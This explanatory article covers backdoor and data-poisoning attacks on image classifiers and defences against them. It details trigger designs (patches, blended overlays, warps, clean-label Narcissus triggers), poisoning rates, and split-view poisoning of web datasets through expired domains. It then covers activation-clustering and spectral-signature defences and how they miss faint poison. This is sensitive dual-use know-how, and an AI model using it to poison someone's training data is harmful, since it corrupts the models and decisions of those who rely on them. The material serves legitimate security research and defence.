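# Backdoors and watermark shortcuts in image classifiers

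## How an image classifier learns a rule nobody wanted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ship" or "carton". A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier output a class an attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. The rest of the time, the classifier works normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with a small share of the training images. Classifiers also learn very similar rules by accident, for instance when the photos of one class carry a website's watermark. Both problems result from the ordinary way of training a classifier.

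### Training

A modern image classifier learns its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. A developer collects images, labels each one, and runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Much of the research on backdoors uses a small dataset called CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

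The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers, writes each layer as $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function $\phi$. The first input, $a_0$, is the picture, which for CIFAR-10 means 3,072 numbers. The last hidden layer outputs the image's representation, which is a list of 512 numbers in ResNet-18, a network used very often in this research. A final layer turns the representation into one score per class. The softmax function converts CIFAR-10's ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

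That final layer computes the score for "dog" as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, plus a constant. Anything the earlier layers encode in those numbers can raise the dog score in the same way, whether it's floppy ears or a coloured square in the corner.

At the start, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The loss is a number that measures how bad they are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the image's label in the dataset, whether or not that label is correct. If the label is "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the loss on that image is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training takes a batch of images, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the batch's average loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

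The loss depends on the pictures and the labels and on nothing else. It has no term for what a dog is.

### Shortcuts

Any cue that predicts the label will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape.

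A network can solve the star-and-moon training set with at least three rules. It can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the data shows which rule the researchers intended. The network's design partly determines which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, and they note that a convolutional network, the standard type for images, could not have taken the location shortcut.

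A spurious correlation is a link in a dataset between a cue and a label that results from how the data were produced and doesn't hold elsewhere. The cue becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about, so it fails when the data change. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that identify cows well in such settings but fail when the cow is on a beach.

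A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen in training. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token visible in one hospital's scans. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, identifying the hospital let the classifier make reasonably good guesses without learning much about pneumonia.

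The standard test would not have caught a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them. Developers normally shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then show cows on grass, so a model can score equally well by detecting either one. To find out which it detects, developers have to test it on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, and they usually need some idea of which cue to vary.

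### Poisoning

If a classifier will learn any cue that predicts the label, someone who can edit the training data can add such a cue. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model does. It is done for three quite different purposes.

Some attackers only want to make the model less accurate. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) illustrates this with flipped labels: pictures of dogs are labelled "parrot" and pictures of parrots "dog", which lowers the model's overall accuracy. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning and notes that it may require a large percentage of bad samples. It is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice because it lowers the ordinary accuracy figures.

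In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, or a handful, while its other predictions stay the same. The attacker has to choose those images before training.

A backdoor lets the attacker wait until after training to choose which images to target. The model learns to respond to a trigger pattern, so the attacker can use any picture that contains it, including one that didn't exist during training. But as NIST points out, the attacker needs some control over both the training data, to plant the pattern, and the test images, to add the pattern to them.

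### Five hundred images with a square

An attacker can pick 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random, paint a small square in the corner of each, set all 500 labels to "dog", and leave the rest unchanged. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses almost exactly this set-up, with a red square.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, here 500 / 50,000, or 1%. The denominator matters when comparing papers. *Checkerboard* (2026), which covers attacks that leave the labels correct, gives each rate both as a share of the whole training set and as a share of the target class. Five hundred images are 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, but the same number would be 10% of its dog images, so confusing the two rates produces a tenfold error.

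About 50 of the 500 images were dogs anyway. The other 450 or so are horses, ships and trucks falsely labeled as dogs. If a network ignores the square and gives each of these a dog probability of 0.01, each has a loss of 4.6, and together they add about 0.04 to the average loss over the dataset. Late in training, when the network fits nearly all the ordinary images, this can be a large part of the remaining loss.

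The network could memorise the 450 exceptions one at a time, or it could learn that a square means "dog", which accounts for all of them at once and is right 500 times out of 500. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, give a similar explanation. They say triggers are easy to learn because poisoned images share a similar pattern and it takes only a few neurons to tie that pattern to a label. They also attached a tiny two-layer branch to a deeper network and trained both together. Early in training, the branch responded to the trigger more reliably than the deeper network did, but was worse at recognising the actual objects.

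Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the example, that means stamping the square on the 9,000 test images that are not dogs and counting how many come out as "dog". Writing $f$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the square, and $y$ for the true label:

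$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = \text{dog} \mid y \neq \text{dog}]$$

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), omits the condition on the right and includes all test images in its formula. With that formula, even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on CIFAR-10, because it would correctly label the real dogs as dogs.

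An attacker wants a backdoored model to classify clean images accurately and to assign marked images to a class the attacker chose. For example, it should classify an image of a horse correctly, but classify the same image as a dog when a square is added to the corner. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a similar experiment, in which 500 marked images from one other class were added to CIFAR-10 with the label "dog". The resulting model had a clean accuracy of 92.55% and classified 94.30% of marked test images from that other class as dogs. A network trained on clean data had a clean accuracy of 92.67% and classified none of the marked images as dogs.

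That test is a bit easy for the attacker, because the trigger only had to work on one kind of picture. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a harder test, in which a white square of 3 by 3 pixels had to work on every class at a poisoning rate of 1%. The ASR was 74.20%, with a clean accuracy of 93.12%. At that ASR, the classifier in the running example would label nearly 6,700 of the 9,000 test images as dogs. So a 1% attack with a plain square works most of the time, though descriptions of backdoors sometimes suggest that it is almost certain to work. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increased the ASR to 89.52%.

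*BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test suite for attacks and defences, lists a clean accuracy of 93.65% for the same type of network after normal training. The backdoored model is about half a percentage point lower, a difference of 53 test images out of 10,000. This gap is hard to read as a warning sign, because the 2023 experiments covered ten attacks at the 1% rate, and four of the backdoored models scored slightly above the normal figure.

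Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of their poisoned dataset, so the number of poisoned images varied from model to model. Models trained on more poisoned images gave triggered images the attacker's label more strongly, but their outputs on clean images did not change with the number of poisoned images.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't detect a backdoor because none of the 10,000 test images has a square on it, so the rule never applies. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker's model has to pass such a test, because the user measures accuracy on their own images and rejects any model that falls short.

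Testing can even favor the backdoored model. CIFAR-10 comes with a separate test set, but many developers download a single set of images and hold some back for testing. If the attacker had poisoned 1% of that whole set, 100 of every 10,000 held-out images would carry the square and the label "dog". The backdoored model would answer "dog" for those images and be marked correct. A model without the backdoor would miss about 90 of them and look 0.9 percentage points less accurate, so a developer choosing between the two by test score would pick the backdoored one.

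A classifier can learn to rely on a mark that nobody planted. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos from the web, Chinese watermarks appear on pictures labelled "carton". Models trained on it tend to predict "carton" when such a watermark is on a picture of something else.

### Who controls what

Whether a defence works depends a lot on what its designer assumes the attacker and defender can do. In the original *BadNets* scenario, the attacker trains the network. The user sends off a network design and gets back finished weights, so the attacker can change anything during training.

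Most of the defences that matter here assume a weaker attacker. Zhu and colleagues set out fairly standard assumptions. The attacker can modify the training data in any way before releasing it, but has no access to anything else, such as the network's design or the loss. The defender downloads the data and runs the whole training process, so they can inspect every image, compute its representation, drop suspicious examples, or change the training procedure. These assumptions plausibly describe someone who trains their own model on images from a third party.

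The assumptions vary from paper to paper. Tran and colleagues also leave the training to the user, but their attacker knows the network design and the training algorithm. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call it standard to assume that the defender has a separate set of trusted clean images. These images help a lot because they give the defender something to compare against. Zhu and colleagues' defender has only the downloaded dataset, doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and can't know whether there is one, so the defence also has to be safe to run on data that nobody has tampered with.

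## How poisoned images plant a trigger

The red square in the corner is one case of a general method. An attacker takes a training set of $N$ labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$, picks a subset $P$, and replaces every pair in it:

$$(x_i, y_i) \;\longrightarrow\; (T(x_i),\, y_i') \qquad \text{for } i \in P$$

$T$ is the trigger function. It can paint a square, lay a faint image over the whole picture, or bend the picture slightly.

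In a dirty-label attack, the attacker relabels pictures from other classes as the target class $t$, so a horse with a square is labeled as a dog. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a dog with a square is still labeled as a dog.

Either way, the attacker wants both a high attack success rate (ASR) and a high clean accuracy, but these goals can conflict. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) points out that the model should treat the trigger as sufficient but not necessary for the target class. If too many of the training images of dogs have a square, the model may stop recognising dogs without one.

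### Why networks learn a trigger so quickly

The square is the same every time, while dogs vary a lot. The arithmetic of the final layer shows why this matters. Call a picture's representation $h(x)$ and the final layer's weights for "dog" $w$. With softmax and cross-entropy, a training step on one picture changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \lambda(1-p)\,h(x) \ \text{ if the label is "dog"}, \qquad \Delta w = -\lambda\, p\, h(x) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

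where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives to "dog" and $\lambda$ is the step size. Suppose, for simplicity, that the square adds the same vector $u$ to every representation. Each poisoned picture then adds $\lambda(1-p)u$ to the dog weights. In an untrained ten-class network, $p$ is around 0.1, so the push is close to full strength, and all the poisoned pictures push the same way. Almost nothing pushes back, because pictures with other labels don't have the square. Brown fur gets pushes in both directions, since horses and deer have it too. Eventually $w \cdot u$ is so large that any picture with a square gets a high dog score, whatever else is in it.

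Real networks also adjust their earlier layers to detect the trigger. In a handwritten-digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in a road-sign classifier, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how fast networks learn triggers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks separately and tracked the average loss on poisoned images and on clean ones. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Poisoned-image loss also fell faster for attacks with higher success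 rates. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need many more poisoned images.

A poisoning rate of 10% makes the effect look stronger than it would in a stealthier attack, because the loss falls faster at higher rates. The curves are also averages. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and many clean images have a low loss after about 20 epochs. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that the defence built on this finding could not reliably stop. Models seem to have a strong tendency to learn poisoned images quickly, but this is probably not true in every case.

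Networks can also learn triggers from few examples. Li and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four had success rates of nearly 100% when 0.5% of the training images, or 250, were poisoned. Two of the strongest still worked with 50 or 100 poisoned images. The researchers left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that developers normally use, because it weakens backdoors, so these results somewhat favour the attacker.

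### Triggers that are harder to find

The fixed patch in *BadNets* is easy to see, but it also works on physical objects. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a road sign. All three backdoored models classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photo, and Abbasi and colleagues note that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

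The backdoor also survived some retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new classifier correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. In a classifier that never had a backdoor, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

A defender who can see the training data can catch a patch by looking through the pictures and noticing, for example, that a picture of a horse with a sticker on it is labelled "dog". The defender can also search for a pattern that works on every picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) describes how the defence Neural Cleanse does this with a finished model. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that can make the model assign pictures to that class, and it treats the class as suspicious if its patch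 is abnormally small compared with the others.

The Blended attack makes the mark harder to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix a second image $k$ into the whole picture:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)x$$

The second image can be a cartoon or random noise. The attacker uses a small $\alpha$ in the training images, so that a person checking them is unlikely to notice it, and a larger $\alpha$ when using the backdoor. A checker can't detect the attack from any single corner of the picture, but the labels are still false, so the pictures look mislabelled.

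Chen and colleagues tested this on face recognition, with an attacker who knew neither the network nor the training data. The dataset had about 600,000 photos of 1,283 people. Adding 115 poisoned photos gave an attack success rate above 80%. With sunglasses as the trigger, 57 were enough for more than 90%, even when the glasses were only faintly visible in the training photos. These additions were about 0.02% and 0.01% of the dataset. But the average person had only about 470 photos, so 57 more would make up roughly a tenth of that person's total.

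Nguyen and Tran's WaNet attack warps the picture instead of adding anything to it. It shifts a coarse grid of points slightly and smoothly moves the pixels in between, using the same distortion for every poisoned picture. In a test where people had to tell altered pictures from clean ones, they misjudged 38.6% of the warped pictures, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch and 1.4% of those with an overlay. People still caught about six in ten warped pictures, so the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong.

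Networks trained in the ordinary way on warped pictures learned a shortcut. They relied on small pixel-level artefacts left by the warping instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse could detect the resulting backdoor. Nguyen and Tran solved this by also training on pictures with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp predicted the target class. The CIFAR-10 model then had an ASR of 99.55% and a clean accuracy of 94.15%. But in this attack the attacker runs the training. About 30% of the training pictures have one kind of warp or the other, which is a lot for an outsider to add unnoticed to someone else's dataset.

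*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) defines a sample-specific attack as one in which no two poisoned images have the same trigger. An encoder network hides a short string representing the target class in each image, as faint noise that depends on the image. Comparing the poisoned images pixel by pixel therefore won't reveal a common pattern. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many older tools for cleaning datasets or reconstructing triggers work on reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers.

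A network can learn one rule from triggers that differ between images. The poisoned images all contain the same hidden string, put there by the same encoder. The vector $u$ in the explanation above can come from different pixel changes, as long as the network's layers turn them into a similar change in the representation.

### How faint a trigger can be

A trigger can be invisible to people and still be easy for a network to detect. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) explain this with a simplified two-class model in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. The attacker adds a fixed vector $\delta$ to a share $\rho$ of the inputs and gives them all the target label. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model's error on clean inputs and its error on triggered inputs are both at most a constant multiple of a clean model's ordinary error.

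Their upper bounds on the two errors are

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R}{1-\rho} + C\left(\frac{H}{1-\rho}\right)^{a}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{H}{\rho}\right)^{a}$$

$R$ is the ordinary error of learning from the mixed data. $H$ measures how much clean data lies far from the centre of its class in the direction of the trigger. $C$ and $a$ depend on the loss. The bounds hold if the trigger is large enough compared with the difference between the classes in the trigger's direction.

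At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean bound multiplies $R$ by about 1.01 and the triggered bound multiplies it by 100. A low rate therefore barely affects clean accuracy but can make the trigger unreliable. More training data usually shrinks $R$ but doesn't affect $H$, which shrinks only if the trigger moves images further from where clean images lie.

For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the squared length of the trigger has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. But if clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger succeeds. Photographs come close to this because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so many combinations of small pixel changes rarely occur in clean pictures. A network can learn that such a change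 always goes with one label, even though a person doesn't notice it.

Making a trigger more visible still helps the attacker. When Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a corner patch on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 30 (out of 255), the attack success rate rose from 87% to 99%. They also found that WaNet changed the low-variance directions of the data relatively more than a patch did, as the theory predicts for an effective trigger.

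The theorems cover a fixed trigger with false labels and assume that the poisoning rate stays the same as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the rate shrinks towards zero, which is the relevant case when an attacker poisons a few hundred images in a dataset of hundreds of millions.

### Keeping the labels correct

A false label is the weak point of every attack so far. Someone who looks through the data, or runs another classifier over it, can find the horses labelled "dog". Barni and colleagues wanted to remove that clue. Their attack, known as SIG, adds a faint background signal to pictures of the target class and leaves the labels alone. On road signs the signal is a pattern of stripes,

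$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f / m)$$

where $j$ is the pixel's column, $m$ is the width of the picture, $f$ is the number of waves and $\Delta$ is their strength. Checking labels against pictures finds nothing wrong, because nothing is wrong with the labels.

The factor $(1-p)$ makes this attack difficult. Once a network recognises dogs, $p$ is close to 1 on every dog picture, with or without stripes, so the push towards the trigger disappears. On a horse labelled "dog", $p$ stays low until the network has learned the trigger or memorised the picture. Barni and colleagues therefore had to alter far more images. With the digit 4 as the target, altering 20% of its training pictures gave an ASR of 23%, and altering 30% gave 67%. At the 30% rate, making the signal twice as strong at test time as in training raised the ASR to 86%. The results on road signs are harder to judge because the reported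 averages cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

Attackers have found two main ways around the problem. One, the label-consistent attack, first makes the target-class pictures harder to recognise, for example with small adversarial changes to the pixels. This keeps $p$ low, so the arbitrary trigger added afterwards is still useful to the network.

Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack instead designs the trigger to suit the class. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public images of other things, briefly trains it further on pictures of the target class, and looks for the small change that makes it most confident about that class:

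$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{stand-in}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

$D_t$ is the attacker's collection of target-class pictures, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attacker needs no training pictures from any other class. For example, the attacker could be a person who contributes photos of their own face to a face-recognition dataset and never sees anyone else's.

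Zeng and colleagues compared attacks on three datasets. They poisoned 25 images in CIFAR-10, three in the celebrity-face dataset PubFig and 50 in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | false | 88.12 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
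| Fixed patch (BadNets) | correct | 2.60 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Overlay (Blended) | false | 77.99 | 30.17 | 0.47 |
| Overlay (Blended) | correct | 1.40 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Label-consistent | correct | 3.21 | 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Narcissus | correct | 97.36 | 99.89 | 85.81 |

With the same patch and 25 images, false labels raised the ASR from 2.60% to 88.12%, as the first two rows show. Success rates vary too much for any one to be treated as typical. The patch with false labels worked well on CIFAR-10 but almost never on Tiny-ImageNet. The 25 images here also worked better than 500 with a small white square did in the 2023 experiments, so the patch and the training set-up evidently matter a great deal.

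The attacker boosts Narcissus at test time by making its trigger three times as strong as in the training images. Even then, the trigger is fainter than those of most of the other attacks.

Its trigger shifts images towards the inside of the target class, while Wang and colleagues' best trigger shifts them in a direction where clean data hardly vary. The two are compatible because the labels differ. With false labels, the network has to learn whatever separates the poisoned pictures from the rest, so an isolated direction is ideal. With correct labels, it has little need to learn this, so it helps if the trigger builds on something the network already associates with the class.

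If a clean-label attack puts a trigger in a large part of one class, the model becomes worse at recognising ordinary members of that class, and a defender can detect this by comparing accuracy across classes. The plain patch with correct labels had to be on about 70% of the target class's images to be effective, whereas Narcissus used 0.5% and didn't reduce accuracy on that class. Zeng and colleagues also report that attempts to remove the trigger reduce clean accuracy first, because the trigger is as persistent as the class's natural features. A simple check for high-frequency noise caught the original Narcissus attack, but an adaptive attack with a smoother trigger evaded it.

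The trigger doesn't need to appear in the training data. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier attacks that subtly change target-class pictures so that the network represents them like pictures of another class with the trigger on them. The attacker shows the actual trigger only at test time. With 25 CIFAR-10 images, two attacks of this kind had success rates of 4.87% and 6.00%, and only on one source class. Newer methods appear to be much stronger. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) imperceptibly change a small number of target-class images to prepare a model for a physical trigger. On faces and animals, their attack beat dirty-label attacks in some difficult physical settings.

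Early clean-label attacks may have needed high poisoning rates partly because they picked images at random, an explanation given in *Wicked Oddities*. Some images contribute much more to the backdoor than others.

Yasur, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, survey 18 attacks on image classifiers and divide them first into trigger-containing and trigger-free. They see a trend towards adaptive and sample-specific triggers. They also propose a standard way of reporting results, which would be useful because a success rate means little without the poisoning rate, the share of the target class and what the attacker knew.

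### Getting images into a web dataset

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can change someone else's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider would do it. Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the pictures would be expensive and legally difficult. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. Anyone training on it has to download the images from the original websites, possibly years after the maintainers made the list.

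After a dataset's list of image addresses is compiled, some of the websites' domain names expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can serve any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset later gets that picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They estimated that control over 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M, would have cost $60. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. Collecting the list for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, domains for 0.1% of its images were already available for less than $1,000.

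The attacker can't change the captions, but they can buy domains whose images already have useful captions and replace the pictures. The result resembles a dirty-label attack.

To test the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The model assigned the chosen picture to the attacker's class in 60% of cases. The poisoning targeted particular pictures, so the result doesn't directly show that a backdoor would work at such a low rate. They cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors in models of this kind, but with much smaller datasets.

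The researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found no malicious case, only a domain reseller that returned advertisements.

Some maintainers have since added cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short code computed from the original file, and it no longer matches if even one pixel changes. By the paper's 2024 revision, six datasets had hashes: LAION-400M, three parts of the larger LAION-5B, and the caption datasets CC3M and CC12M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes.

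Checking images against their original hashes also rejects many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others for ordinary reasons. A developer who requires a match would therefore lose about 60% of the available images, and would still accept any image that an attacker had put online before the maintainers computed the hashes.

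## Finding poisoned images in a network's representations

A defender can also look for poisoned images by training a network on all the data, backdoor included, and comparing the network's representations of the images in each class. The defender then deletes the suspicious images and trains a new network on the rest.

These defences only work if the network represents poisoned images differently from clean ones. The numbers in a representation can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, called latent space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that these defences assume the poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate clusters there, while the images of any other class form just one.

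### Why false labels split a class

A horse with a red square and the label "dog" still looks like a horse. The network also has to recognise thousands of ordinary horses, so its layers go on detecting horse features, and the trigger has to outweigh them. Suppose again that the square adds a vector $u$ to the representation $h(x)$. Leaving out the constants in the final layer, the dog score beats the horse score only if

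$$(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{horse}}) \cdot u \;>\; (w_{\text{horse}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot h(x)$$

The right-hand side is the lead that "horse" would have without the square. A clear picture of a horse has a big lead, so $u$ has to be big too. But the loss is low whenever the probability of "dog" is high, which can happen even if the marked horse ends up far from every real dog.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 7, 8 and 9 merged into one class, which they poisoned with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. In the network's representations, the poisoned images clustered together, close to the ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated, probably because the network was never trained to distinguish them.

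### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' defence looks for the two clusters directly. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, groups the training images' representations by class, and uses a standard statistical method to compress each representation to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. Then 2-means clustering splits each class in two. It places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its points, until nothing changes.

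2-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** If an attacker can have poisoned at most 15% of a class, a cluster with less than 15% of the images is suspicious. Clean classes often split roughly in half, but some split 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the other one. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.
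- **Reclassification.** The defender trains another network without the cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's images. If more of them come out as some other class than as their own label, they are probably poison. This test worked best, but it needs a second round of training.

In the original tests on the digit dataset MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of images correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. On traffic signs, the method made no mistakes with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned. Those are large shares, but the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor in the traffic-sign model with 10% or less, so they didn't test the method on a small attack there.

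Detection worked less well in later tests. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the representations of clean and poisoned images separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Clean data can also cause false alarms. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included images with a trigger.

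### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry's defence doesn't try to split the class into clusters. It looks for the direction in which the class is most spread out, on the theory that a group of distant poisoned images will stretch the class towards itself. For each class, the defender does the following:

1. Compute the representation $h_i$ of every image with that label, and the average $\bar h$.
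2. Subtract the average from each representation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of greatest variance.
4. Give each image the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on what is left.

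Suppose, for example, that each representation has only two numbers and that ten images have the label "dog". Eight are clean dogs, one at each of the points $(\pm 3, \pm 1)$ and $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. Two are marked horses, both at $(0, 10)$. The average of all ten is $(0, 2)$. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 16.8 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so $v$ is the second axis. Each marked horse scores $(10-2)^2 = 64$, while each clean dog scores $(1-2)^2 = 1$ or $(-1-2)^2 = 9$. Removing the three highest-scoring images eliminates both horses and one clean dog.

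In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and $\Delta$ is the gap between the averages of the two groups, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance in the direction of the gap. Here, that is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 16$. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the groups, with an error below $\varepsilon$ in each, whenever

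$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the gap has to be about 8 standard deviations. At 1% it has to be about 24, so small attacks are harder to find. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example doesn't meet it (100 is less than 150), and the method works anyway.

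Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 marked images to a class of 5,000, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. In the attack on "dog" mentioned earlier, the defence removed all but one of the 500 images. The ASR fell from 94.30% to zero, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In the worst of the main results, the defence missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the "bird" class, but the ASR still fell from 74.20% to 2.00%. A network trained on clean data misclassified 1.20% of the same marked images as birds.

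Merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class made the class more varied but didn't break the method. The method failed on raw pixels, because the trigger doesn't stand out until the network amplifies it.

The defence discards many clean images, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose and has to filter all ten. Guarding against 500 poisoned images means deleting 750 from each class, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean. The defender also has to guess how many images are poisoned and choose a layer to examine. Tran and colleagues used one near the end of the network, where the method removed the most poisoned images on average. But *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) cites previous work reporting that the difference between poisoned and clean images can be clearest in an earlier layer.

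### When the top direction misses the poison

If the two marked horses in the example move from $(0, 10)$ to $(0, 4)$, they are still well away from every dog, but the variance along the second axis falls to 3.36, below the 4 along the first. The top direction becomes the first axis, along which the horses score 0 and the dogs score 1 or 9, so the defence deletes three clean dogs and keeps both horses.

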